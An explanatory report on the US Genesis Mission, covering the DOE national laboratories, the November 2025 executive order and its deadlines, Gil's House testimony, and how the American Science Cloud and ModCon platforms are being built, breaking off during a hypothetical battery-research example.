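# The Genesis Mission and AI for science at the US national laboratories

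## The national laboratories and their use of AI before the Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The mission is a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence, and it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. DOE announced a consortium for outside partners on 9 February 2026 and published 26 scientific and technical challenges for its 17 national laboratories on 12 February, as Zhang reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026).

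### Who runs and pays for the laboratories

The laboratories go back to the Second World War, when the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to help build the atomic bomb. DOE, which dates from 1977, owns all 17 laboratories but runs only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors run the other 16. Some contractors are universities or non-profit institutes, and others are companies that these institutions set up to run a laboratory, often with industrial partners. Gallo explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) that contractors are exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring, which makes it easier to recruit scientists. A contract lasts up to five years at a time but is often renewed. Battelle, a non-profit institute, has operated Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State under the same contract since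 1964.

DOE therefore steers the laboratories through budgets, contracts and yearly grades. Every year, the Office of Science, which funds most of DOE's basic research, evaluates the contractors of its ten laboratories. The result determines the contractor's fee and can add years to the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. People disagree about whether this supervision is too tight or too loose. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that DOE staff double-check decisions that belong to laboratory managers. Congress's auditors, however, have listed DOE's contract management as a high risk for waste and fraud since the early 1990s.

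Each laboratory reports to one office within DOE. The spending figures below come from Gallo and cover federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024.

| Laboratory | DOE office in charge | Operator | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 4,584 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | 3,918 |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 2,189 |
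| Oak Ridge | Science | UT-Battelle | 2,091 |
| Pacific Northwest | Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | 1,586 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Science | University of California | 1,140 |
| Argonne | Science | UChicago Argonne | 1,076 |
| Brookhaven | Science | Brookhaven Science Associates | 748 |
| SLAC | Science | Stanford University | 527 |
| Fermilab | Science | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | 424 |
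| Thomas Jefferson | Science | Jefferson Science Associates | 182 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Science | Princeton University | 136 |
| Ames | Science | Iowa State University | 39 |
| Idaho | Nuclear Energy | Battelle Energy Alliance | 1,594 |
| Rockies (formerly National Renewable Energy Laboratory) | Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation | Alliance for Energy Innovation | 848 |
| Savannah River | Environmental Management | Battelle Savannah River Alliance | 250 |
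| National Energy Technology | Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy | DOE | not listed |

The 16 contractor-run laboratories spent a total of $21.3 billion, half of it at the three laboratories at the top of the table. Those three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent nuclear proliferation. Much of its research is secret. The NNSA also receives most of DOE's money. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the administration's request for the NNSA at $32.8 billion, out of $53.9 billion for the whole department.

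The Office of Science has a budget of $8.25 billion for 2026. It pays for research into how nature works, from the structure of the proton to the chemistry of soils, usually without a product in mind. Much of that money goes to universities. The applied energy offices focus on more practical work. The Office of Nuclear Energy, for instance, tries to keep existing reactors running and get new designs built, while the Office of Electricity works on the grid.

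Four days before the executive order, DOE changed who supervises these offices. Darío Gil, a former IBM executive who is under secretary for science and directs the Genesis Mission, had overseen the Office of Science and several applied energy offices. The reorganisation gave him a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum but moved nuclear energy, fossil energy and electricity to another under secretary, as McKenzie reported in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (2025). Gil still has line authority over the Office of Science, but it is in charge of only ten of the 17 laboratories the mission covers.

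### User facilities and scattered data

Many of the laboratories' best-known machines are user facilities, which are large instruments or computing centres that outside researchers can apply to use. At an X-ray light source, where fast electrons give off intense X-rays, a university team might get a few days of beam time to take measurements of its crystals. The DOE Office of Science supports five such light sources, two neutron sources and five centres for nanoscience, along with particle accelerators, fusion experiments, a genome institute and supercomputers. Its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* gives a total of 27 facilities and nearly 39,000 users a year, though most other documents give 28 facilities.

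Visitors take their results home, so a good deal of the data these machines produce sits on university computers. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, lists further obstacles to sharing data. The laboratories run on different networks, agencies may share only what security rules and statutes allow, and large experiments often have foreign partners with a say over the data. The analysis points out that an executive order cannot remove these obstacles, because doing so takes legal agreements and trust as well as compatible software.

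The way DOE funds the facilities also kept them separate. The DOE Office of Science's *Integrated Research Infrastructure Architecture Blueprint Activity* (2023) describes each of the 28 as an independent enterprise with its own sponsor, funding and management. Managers had good reason to serve their own facility's users, but little reason to adopt another facility's file format or login system. A chemist who wanted to combine X-ray measurements from Argonne with neutron measurements from Oak Ridge, then analyse both on a supercomputer at Berkeley, would typically have needed a separate application and account at each place and had to reconcile the files by hand.

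### From simulation to autonomous laboratories

The national laboratories used AI long before the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the department's support for the underlying mathematics and computer science to the 1960s and describes decades of AI use in individual research programmes. Nuclear physicists, for example, have used neural networks to reconstruct particle collisions from detector signals. Programmes mostly built tools for their own data.

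The older and larger tradition is *simulation*, calculating how a system behaves from the equations that govern it. A program that simulates turbulence in a fusion device divides the hot gas into millions of small cells, calculates the forces and flows in each one, advances the simulated time by a tiny step and repeats. One run can occupy a supercomputer for days, and a designer may want thousands of runs.

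A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation of a full simulation. To build one for fusion, researchers run the full simulation many times with different settings, then train a neural network to predict the outcome from the settings alone. The network makes each prediction in a fraction of a second, but it tends to fail on settings unlike any in its training runs, so careful users check its most promising results with the full simulation.

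A *digital twin* is a virtual copy of a particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. The operators of a particle accelerator could test a new magnet setting on a twin that reflects that morning's beam before risking it on the real machine.

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that researchers then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. A team at Brookhaven has built a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics using data from the laboratory's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. After the model learns the general patterns in the tracks that particles leave, physicists can adapt it to identify a particle or filter out noise. Zhang reported that Yeonju Go, one of the researchers, put the data behind the study at 300 petabytes, or 300 million gigabytes.

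Whether a larger model is worth building depends on its *scaling law*, a regular relation by which performance improves as data, model size or computing grows. In a common form,

error ≈ c + a/Nᵇ

where N is the amount of training data, c is a floor that more data cannot lower, a is a constant, and b sets how quickly the error falls. If a model of particle tracks has b = 0.5, four times the data halves the part of the error above the floor. If b = 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times the data. Gil told staff at Brookhaven in February 2026 that a problem well suited to AI probably has "good data scaling laws", and that a team which finds them should get much more computing, data and expertise. When the Brookhaven physicists presented their model, Gil said that its results showed the kind of scaling DOE is looking for. Gil also accepted that some problems may not suit AI for now, because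 the data are missing or because they need AI methods that nobody has invented yet.

The remaining two terms describe AI that acts. An *agent* plans and carries out a series of steps with tools. To find a battery fluid that works in the cold, it might search the literature, simulate a candidate molecule and use the result to choose the next one. In an *autonomous laboratory*, AI chooses real experiments and robots carry them out, with little human intervention. CSIS mentions a robot that did 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student does in four years. That robot worked at the University of Liverpool, looking for a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water, and a search algorithm used the results of each batch of chemical mixtures to pick the next. The speed is impressive, but it depends on a robot being able to prepare and test a sample in minutes. An experiment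 that needs a week on a neutron source will not speed up in the same way.

### AlphaFold and the value of a shared dataset

Advocates of AI for science often cite AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, as a success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, and it has done so for nearly every known protein.

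AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures because biologists had spent half a century depositing known structures in a shared archive. The Protein Data Bank began at Brookhaven in 1971 with seven structures. By 2020, when AlphaFold's second version became famous, there were about 170,000 to train on, many of them measured at X-ray light sources like DOE's. Each entry pairs a protein's sequence with the positions of its atoms, in a standard format. Scientific journals had long required authors to deposit a new structure before publishing it, so the archive kept growing and stayed open to everyone. The field also had a sound way to test predictions. Every two years since 1994, teams had competed to predict structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet released, so a program could not score well by memorising known answers.

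The computing came after a long effort by people who were mostly not thinking about AI. Few of the laboratories' own fields have an equivalent. Two detectors may record the same kind of event in different formats, and the notes that explain a run (which settings, which faulty sensor) may exist only in a logbook or in someone's memory. A faster computer would not fix either problem. In *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (2026), a talk to physicists that May, Rameika, the head of DOE's physics programmes, still listed data standards for nuclear physics and written records of such expert knowledge as things to develop.

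### Two forerunners

One of DOE's earlier large joint computing efforts was the Exascale Computing Project, which began in 2016 and prepared the laboratories for computers that perform a billion billion calculations a second. The first American machine of that class arrived in 2022. Gil considers the project a success, but according to Zhang, he told the Brookhaven staff that it centred too much on DOE's computing office and gave less attention to what the new machines would do for physics, chemistry or biology. This criticism is a little harsh, because the project funded about two dozen scientific applications, in subjects as different as wind farms and cosmology. But the computing office ran it, and scientists elsewhere in DOE could reasonably see it as another office's programme.

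The other forerunner was an effort to connect DOE's scattered facilities. In 2020 the same computing office, Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), set up the Integrated Research Infrastructure Task Force to work on linking its supercomputers and networks to DOE's experiments. The task force first described the plan in a March 2021 white paper, *Toward a Seamless Integration of Computing, Experimental, and Observational Science Facilities*. In 2022 the Office of Science widened the effort and brought in more than 150 experts from all 28 user facilities. They interviewed 30 scientists about their work, surveyed 75 existing projects, and sorted researchers' needs into three patterns.

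Some work is urgent, such as at an X-ray laser, where a team needs its data analysed during the experiment so that it can change course before its beam time ends. Other work depends on merging data from several sites, and some needs dependable access to the same resources over a long period. The DOE Office of Science gives an example of urgent analysis that had already worked. At SLAC in California, an X-ray pulse captures the structure of a tiny crystal just before destroying it. DOE's research network carried the data to a supercomputing centre at Berkeley, which analysed them almost as they arrived.

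Links like this one were "point-to-point", meaning that specialists had built each of them for one pair of sites and had to start again for the next pair. The experts recommended a common login, standard interfaces, a shared way of granting computer time and a body to govern the whole system. They expected the social and policy problems to be as real as the technical ones. They did not go as far as deciding what to build.

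A programme to carry out the plan started around the start of 2024. A year later its chair, Bard (2025), still described the design in the future tense, as a layer of software, policy and governance that would sit on top of existing facilities. It covered the computing office's facilities first and "potentially" the wider research system, so Gil's complaint about the Exascale Computing Project could apply here too. When the executive order came out in November 2025, insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis Mission' Research Platform* presented the mission as a continuation of this plan, which had begun under the first Trump administration and advanced under Biden.

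## What the executive order of November 2025 requires

The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) directs the Secretary of Energy to build a single AI platform for science, a decision that the plan for linking DOE's facilities had left open. The order also sets dates for the first steps and makes the President's science adviser responsible for bringing in other agencies. Researchers are to use the platform to train foundation models on federal scientific data and to create agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

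President Trump justified the order as part of a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. He expected it to speed up discovery, strengthen national security and energy supply, and raise the return on public research money. The mission's best-known goal, doubling research productivity within a decade, comes from DOE's announcement and from a letter to staff four days after the order. In that letter, *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*, Gil (2025) gave the national laboratories five years to do so. The order contains neither target, nor a method for measuring scientific productivity.

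### What the platform must contain

The order's own name for the Genesis Mission Platform is the American Science and Security Platform. The Secretary must provide six things on it "to the maximum extent practicable":

- computing power, from the laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services
- AI software for modelling and analysis, including agents that explore possible designs and evaluate experiments
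- predictive models, simulations and programs that optimise a design
- foundation models for each scientific field the platform covers
- secure access to data, whether open, government-held or privately owned, along with synthetic data that DOE's computers generate
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can run or assist

The order sets no minimum for any of these, so two laboratories with a shared login and one good model could count as a start, as could an effort a hundred times larger. A stronger clause makes the Secretary responsible for integrating all the DOE resources that the mission uses into one secure platform. If DOE enforces it, a facility that joins the mission can no longer keep a data format or login system that works only on its own site. The Secretary must also write standard agreements for outside partners, with rules on security and intellectual property.

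### The deadlines

Most of the dated duties fall to the Secretary. The calendar dates below count from 24 November 2025.

| Duty | Responsible | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges | Secretary | 60 days: 23 January 2026 | DOE published 26 challenges on 12 February |
| Review the list and coordinate an expanded one with other agencies | Science adviser | 30 days after the list arrives: 22 February 2026, if it came on the last day | White House announced an expansion on 22 July |
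| Identify available computing, storage and networks | Secretary | 90 days: 22 February 2026 | – |
| Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely | Secretary | 120 days: 24 March 2026 | – |
| Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Secretary | 240 days: 22 July 2026 | – |
| Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Secretary | 270 days: 21 August 2026 | DOE launched part of the platform with the July expansion |
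| Report to the President | Secretary | One year: 24 November 2026, then yearly | – |
| Review and update the challenges | Secretary | Yearly, once the expanded list exists | – |

A dash means the outcome is unclear. The order does not require DOE to publish its inventory, data plan or yearly report, so the department may have finished them without announcing it. Similarly, the deadline in the first row was for sending the list to the White House, not for publishing it.

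The expanded list seems to have come late. When the Department of Energy published its 26 challenges in February, the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was still looking forward to adding other agencies' challenges, according to the department. The White House announced the new ones in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), five months after the date in the table. The list now has 33 challenges.

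For the demonstration, Gil promised an early version of the platform within the year, in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reports that the launch was part of the expansion to other agencies. DOE opened the American Science Cloud, which gives researchers a single point of access to computing, data and models at many sites, and granted access to 342 organisations in the first round. Opening a system to users does not quite show that it works on a challenge. But the Secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, and only if there was money for it, so this deadline was easy to meet.

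On the anniversary, the Department of Energy published a fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The yearly report to the President is a separate document with stricter requirements. It must cover how far the laboratories have integrated their systems, who uses the platform, and any measurable scientific advances. It must also list any further legal authority or help from other agencies that the mission needs.

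### Who is in charge

Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, is responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE. The order allows him to delegate its daily operation to a senior political appointee, and Gil has that job. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that brings together the heads of departments with an interest in research.

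In its November 2025 fact sheet, DOE described itself as leading the mission in coordination with the science adviser, but in July 2026 the White House called the mission "led by the White House." In practice, DOE has the advantage of owning the laboratories and supercomputers. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, expected Gil to lead the technical work and Kratsios to shape the strategy. They pointed out that DOE is the only agency with specific tasks and concluded that cooperation between agencies was more of an aspiration. That was a fair reading in December 2025, but by July 2026 more than 15 agencies had signed up and promised data, facilities and research money.

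Gil has less authority within DOE than his title suggests. The reorganisation of 20 November 2025 left him with five offices: the Office of Science, the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, a new Office of Fusion, an office for technology roadmaps, and one for commercialising inventions, which used to report directly to Wright. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) also lists 13 non-defence laboratories under Gil, presumably the Office of Science's ten plus Idaho, Rockies and the National Energy Technology Laboratory, but those last three report to energy offices he does not control. The Department of Energy's *Realignment Nov 2025* (2025) shows that the NNSA kept its own under secretary. Gil therefore needs other officials' cooperation at the seven laboratories outside the Office of Science, though Wright outranks them all and can settle disputes.

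It is unclear how much the new offices changed. DOE's slides showed the fusion research programme moving from the Office of Science to the Office of Fusion. A month later, DOE had still not decided which parts would move, apart from one programme that works with fusion companies (Zhang, 2025, *House Science Committee Questions DOE Science Chief About Agency Reorganization*). Both offices report to Gil in any case. He said the fusion and computing offices would focus on fostering new industries. A former senior manager in the Office of Science told the journalist Adrian Cho that creating them might be a "performative" gesture towards the White House's priorities.

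Gil told FedScoop in February 2026 that he was accountable for the mission's success, and that his job was to balance mission, team, infrastructure and budget. He declined to say how much the mission would cost.

### What an order cannot do

Only Congress can appropriate money, so neither Gil nor Trump can decide the budget. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that an executive order cannot create new legal powers either. The drafters therefore wrote seven clauses, including those on the first demonstration and on joint funding competitions, to apply only if money is available. The mission began with money from other sources, including a budget law that Congress had passed in July 2025.

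An executive order cannot bind a later president, who can revoke it with a signature. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Trump's own term ends in January 2029, but the target of doubling research productivity runs to about 2035. If a later president revoked the order, supercomputers would keep running and signed contracts would still hold, but the shared rules and the pressure on agencies to cooperate would be easier to lose. In an interview with Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" and said it could not succeed at the scale he wants "without Congress making it their own".

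The order is also difficult to enforce. It gives nobody a right to sue, so DOE risks at most the President's displeasure if it misses a deadline. Jamison (2025) saw this as the main danger in *Trump's Genesis Mission Needs the One Thing Washington Hates*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Jamison supported the mission but feared that bureaucracy would stifle it unless Trump made compliance non-negotiable. Presidential pressure could hurry a reluctant official, but it could not override a privacy law that forbids an agency to share its records or replace funding that Congress has not provided.

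### The Manhattan Project and Apollo comparisons

The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported at the launch that Wright also compared the mission to the Apollo programme. These comparisons describe the work poorly, although the Manhattan Project did give DOE some of its laboratories. Both earlier projects had a single goal that anyone could check: a working bomb, and astronauts on the Moon and safely back before 1970. The Genesis Mission has a long list of challenges and a productivity target that nobody has yet defined.

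The earlier projects also had far more money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion today. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time, and at its peak NASA took more than 4% of all federal spending. Trump's order came with no funding, whereas President Kennedy asked Congress for the funds in the same speech in which he proposed the Moon landing.

In his letter, Gil wrote that the government had run the Manhattan Project alone and in secret, whereas the Genesis Mission needs partners because the private sector now carries out two-thirds of American research and development. This overstates the contrast a little. DuPont built the reactors that made the plutonium, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. Still, those contractors worked on the government's terms, while companies today own many of the computers and AI models that DOE wants to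 use, and can turn it down.

### Gil's testimony to the House

On 10 December 2025, Gil was the only witness at a House Science Committee hearing on the mission. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that he told members it would mark a "before and after" in how the country does science and engineering. DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers run experiments on their own and use the results to choose the next ones. Other teams were using AI to look for common materials that could replace scarce ones and to shorten the time needed to design and build a nuclear plant.

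Gil argued for urgency by saying that AI models can be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and an adversary that adopted them first would be "1,000x better". Such speedups are plausible when a surrogate model replaces a slow simulation, but it does not follow that an adversary would gain a thousandfold lead in research, because making samples and waiting for beam time would still take as long as before. If the simulation took up half of a project's time, making it 1,000 times faster would cut the project's total time by almost half. That would roughly double the pace of research, which is what the mission promises.

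He emphasized data more than computers. He said DOE would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field" to prepare datasets that AI can learn from, and that AI would move beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering only after that.

Jeff Hurd, a Republican from Colorado, asked about timing. Gil gave no timeframe, although his letter twelve days earlier had promised results within a decade. He did offer several measures of success: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. DOE can measure most of these fairly easily, but they describe the tools and their use, and all of them could improve without any additional discoveries.

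Gil told members that DOE would not duplicate other agencies' work, and that every relevant agency had already been in touch about using what DOE was building. He called universities "a pillar" of the mission. He wanted more students who know both a physical science and computing, and wanted them to spend time at the national laboratories.

The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported both the mission and the new structure. He called the reorganisation "common-sense" and presented it as an answer to Chinese competition (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, 2025). Democrats mostly liked the idea of the mission but doubted the administration's commitment to science. Deborah Ross of North Carolina pointed out that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science for 2026, cancelled billions of dollars in grants and fired scientists. MeriTalk, a government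 technology news site, reported that others worried about energy costs and data privacy. In her opening statement, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, objected to holding the hearing when Wright had not yet appeared before the committee.

On the same day, DOE announced $320 million in awards for AI in science, including money for the American Science Cloud. Zhang noted that some of the awards came from competitions DOE opened in 2024, before the mission existed.

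## How the shared platform is built

On the day Gil testified, DOE announced more than $320 million in awards to begin building the Genesis Mission Platform. According to DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the money went to four initiatives: the American Science Cloud (AmSC), the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), 14 robotics and automation projects, and 37 awards for research on AI methods and data. AmSC connects the laboratories' computers and data, and ModCon builds the shared AI software that runs on them.

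### The first $320 million

Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy that follows government contracts, broke the total down by award:

| Award | $ million | Led by or including |
|---|---|---|
| AI investments | 87 | An "AlphaFold for Microelectronics" at Argonne, humanoid laboratory robots at Brookhaven |
| Computing institutes | 78.8 | An institute for AI and data, led by Argonne |
| Computing for chemistry and materials | 47.6 | AI agents that look for new materials, at Berkeley |
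| American Science Cloud | 40 | Oak Ridge |
| ModCon | 30 | Argonne |
| Research at user facilities | 30 | – |

These amounts add up to $313.4 million, which leaves about $7 million unaccounted for. AmSC and ModCon together received $70 million, a little over a fifth of the total. Most of the rest pays for separate research projects, some of which look like ordinary computational science. The two computing awards in the second and third rows belong to SciDAC, a programme that has paired scientists with computing specialists for more than two decades. The Department of Energy's list for chemistry and materials includes a project on numerical methods for quantum matter whose title does not include the term AI.

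AmSC is also older than the mission. Congress appropriated its $40 million four months before Trump signed the order, and the Genesis Mission then adopted the project, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. In *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)*, the Department of Energy had asked the laboratories to plan for $40 million but to describe what they could add with up to $75 million. It awarded the smaller sum, to teams at Oak Ridge, Fermilab, Berkeley and Thomas Jefferson. Papka (2025), who leads Argonne's work on the Oak Ridge project, puts Argonne's share at $4 million.

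### The American Science Cloud

AmSC is a layer of software and agreements over machines that the laboratories already run, and it has no large data centre of its own. A Department of Energy presentation from March 2026 lists 17 "infrastructure partners", ranging from supercomputing centres to a digital twin of a fusion device. They belong to 12 national laboratories and one company, General Atomics. The three nuclear weapons laboratories are not among them, because AmSC serves open science. The NNSA pays for its own teams to work on the platform.

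Deborah Bard, who chaired the earlier programme to connect DOE's facilities, is AmSC's product manager. In *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)*, Bard (2026) names the people in charge of each part. The table below lists their laboratories.

| Part | What it provides | Laboratories in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure services | A common way to run software and store files at every site | Oak Ridge, Berkeley, Argonne |
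| Data services | Catalogues, data cleaning and transfers | Thomas Jefferson, Oak Ridge |
| Model services | A catalogue of models and records of how teams trained them | Oak Ridge, Argonne |
| At-scale services | Software for large simulations, training and inference | Argonne, Berkeley |
| Intelligent interfaces | Chat windows and tools for building agents | Berkeley |
| Virtual organisation | Identity checks and access rights | Oak Ridge, Berkeley |
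| Commercial cloud links | Access to companies' computers | Pacific Northwest, Berkeley |

The platform's lowest layer is its computers and network. The supercomputing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley supply most of the computing power, and the Energy Sciences Network, which Berkeley runs, carries data between all 17 laboratories. Each centre has its own commands for starting a job or checking whether a machine is free. AmSC provides one programming interface for all the centres, so a program can send the same instruction to any site. It also distributes software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

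The common interface comes from the earlier programme that Bard chaired. Developers had been working on it for almost two years when American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* reported that a group was still defining it. Bard's slide about it in April 2026 was labelled "Soon! Work in Progress".

Data services start with a "catalog of catalogs", a single search across the lists of datasets that individual laboratories keep. The data mostly stay where they are until someone needs them. For data that a team has already cleaned, AmSC offers a "lakehouse", a store of large tables that users can query like a database. By April 2026, eight catalogues holding petabytes of data were available through the central search, according to ModCon (2026). The Protein Data Bank, by contrast, put every structure into one format in one archive. AmSC's looser arrangement is quicker to set up, but datasets found through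 the same search may not be compatible.

Once they have data, researchers can search a second catalogue for a model somebody else has trained and adapt it to their problem. *Training* adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, and *inference* uses the trained model to answer questions. AmSC supports both, on laboratory computers and in commercial clouds. Its inference service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so researchers can reuse software they wrote for a commercial language model.

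Inder Monga, AmSC's deputy lead, said in Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026) that the system now also connects scientists to commercial clouds and to the most advanced companies' models. Before this change, Lockwood wrote that, despite its name, AmSC had "virtually nothing to do with any commercial cloud providers".

The agent framework sits on top of these services. It gives a language model a list of tools, such as a data search or a simulation program, and a standard way to call them. A researcher can give the model a request in a chat window or build an agent for a particular task.

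The shared platform depends on authentication and allocation. Under AmSC's plan, one laboratory authenticates a user by checking their identity, and the others accept the result, so users don't need a new account at each site. Logging in does not entitle a user to supercomputer time, so an allocation determines how much they may use.

Bard says that many of the obstacles to a common login involve policy and governance, as the experts who studied DOE's facilities in 2022 had predicted. A laboratory that accepts another's identity check also accepts some risk, and somebody has to be responsible if an intruder steals an account in Tennessee and uses it in California. Computing can be fragmented even within one laboratory. PNNL runs more than 500 separate computing environments, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026).

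AmSC began on 1 October 2025 as a 12-month project. Bard gives four targets for that year:

- after three months, one login for several supercomputing sites
- after six months, two or three research teams running complete projects, from searching for data to adapting a model
- after nine months, an early agent that finds data, trains a model and reasons about the results across several sites
- after 12 months, a first usable version that connects the laboratories and commercial clouds

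The login seems to be behind schedule, at least for the laboratories as a whole. In July 2026, more than six months after the first target date, Monga said the laboratories and user facilities still required "dozens of different login systems". The 12-month version was only meant to be "pre-production", or not yet ready for everyday use. According to American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only approved teams with a Phase I award, the smaller of the mission's two grant sizes, can use it, so the 342 organisations that DOE admitted in July are probably members of those teams.

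### ModCon and its shared software

Fusion and biology groups both need to clean data, test models and run agents, and ModCon exists so that each group doesn't have to write its own software for these tasks. Rick Stevens of Argonne directs the consortium, with a deputy from PNNL. One of its teams sets data standards, another collects good practices, and a third arranges agreements with companies. A team called BASE, which has six groups, does the largest part of the technical work.

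The data preparation group, led by Berkeley, is building agents that turn raw measurements into data a model can learn from. In practice, the group treats a dataset as "AI-ready" if a program can load it with a single command and it comes with a proper description. The group's toolkit works with commercial agents such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

ModCon's standards team wants three kinds of description for data. Metadata are short, structured facts that a search engine can read, a "data card" introduces the dataset, and a longer "datasheet" records how researchers made it and where it might mislead. People are supposed to write the datasheet, though software may produce a first draft, because the datasheet is meant to capture knowledge that exists only in researchers' heads. Rameika's talk listed the same need. Writing datasheets is slow, and ModCon plans to do it only for the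 most important published datasets.

Berkeley also leads model evaluation. The group's test system runs a model on a set of tasks, measures its accuracy, flags unusual failures and posts the results on a public-style leaderboard. Experts review the results. A language model that writes well about chemistry may still propose a molecule that cannot exist, so the tests also check whether answers violate known constraints.

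Argonne leads two groups. One works on *multimodal* reasoning, which combines different kinds of input. Its system, PRISM, is meant to let a scientist ask a question about an image, a graph and a paper together. The other group builds the framework for agents and aims to run thousands of them at once. In one test, it ran 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, through Meta's Llama 3.3 model in 35 minutes, or roughly 670,000 tokens a second. The test used 2,048 of the computing units, or nodes, in Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, about a fifth of the machine. This rate demonstrates capacity but doesn't measure the quality of the agents' conclusions.

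Oak Ridge's group works on "self-improving" models, meaning models that software keeps up to date. For example, if a model predicts the intensity of an X-ray laser's pulses, its predictions drift away from the measurements as the machine changes. The group's program, APEIRON, detects the drift and starts retraining the model on newer data. The difficult part is telling a real change from a broken sensor, since retraining on faulty readings would make the model worse. As of April 2026, the group had built the program but had not finished deploying it at scale.

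PNNL leads the work on safety and security. The group's first agent compiles a dossier on a model from its code, design and outputs. Other agents then attack the model, defend it, estimate how uncertain its predictions are and try to explain them. Gil told FedScoop that this kind of testing had been part of the mission "from day one". Because the checks are automated, they can be rerun whenever a team changes its code. But if the checking agent and the model under test rely on similar language models, they may miss the same problems, so human reviewers are still important.

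ModCon also asked science teams which tasks they most wanted AI to speed up. Seven teams chose surrogate models, more than chose any other task. Five chose writing code, and five chose adversarial evaluation (testing a model by trying to make it fail). Only two chose generating hypotheses. Few teams had answered by April 2026, so the ranking could change, but these scientists seem more interested in faster versions of tools they already use than in AI that proposes ideas.

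### How the software reaches science projects

Sixteen early science teams helped determine what the platform needed, according to ModCon's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026). Their subjects included nuclear power, the electricity grid, particle accelerators and biology. ModCon gave most teams a contact for data and another for partnerships.

ModCon software moves onto AmSC as a supported service when it is ready. ModCon's *Transformational AI and Data* describes a single sign-up route for science teams, with AmSC handling identity, data and computing in the background. A team that builds something useful can offer it to others in the same way. The team writes a "card" that explains what the model or agent does, what it needs and where it fails. ModCon had collected more than 330 cards by April 2026.

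Some of the software is available outside AmSC. ModCon publishes code on GitHub, including "Genesis Skills", which are sets of instructions that teach Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to do particular scientific tasks. ModCon says it wants agents that do not depend on one vendor, and the skills follow an open standard so that other companies' agents can use them. ModCon also organised a hackathon for the teams that won awards in 2026, where each team was supposed to start connecting its own work to the platform.

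### An illustration: one request from start to finish

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. It combines two workflows that Bard describes and assumes that every part of the platform works as planned.

A chemist wants a solid battery material that lets lithium ions through quickly. She asks an agent to find existing data, simulate some candidates, train a surrogate model and propose an experiment.

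1. **Signing in.** The chemist logs in with her own laboratory's account. AmSC confirms her identity and issues digital passes for the other sites. It also checks that she has computer time left.
2. **Finding data.** The agent turns the request into a plan and searches the catalogue. It finds X-ray measurements at Argonne, and neutron measurements at Oak Ridge that show where the lithium atoms sit. It reads the data cards, discards one dataset made at the wrong temperature and converts the others to the same units.
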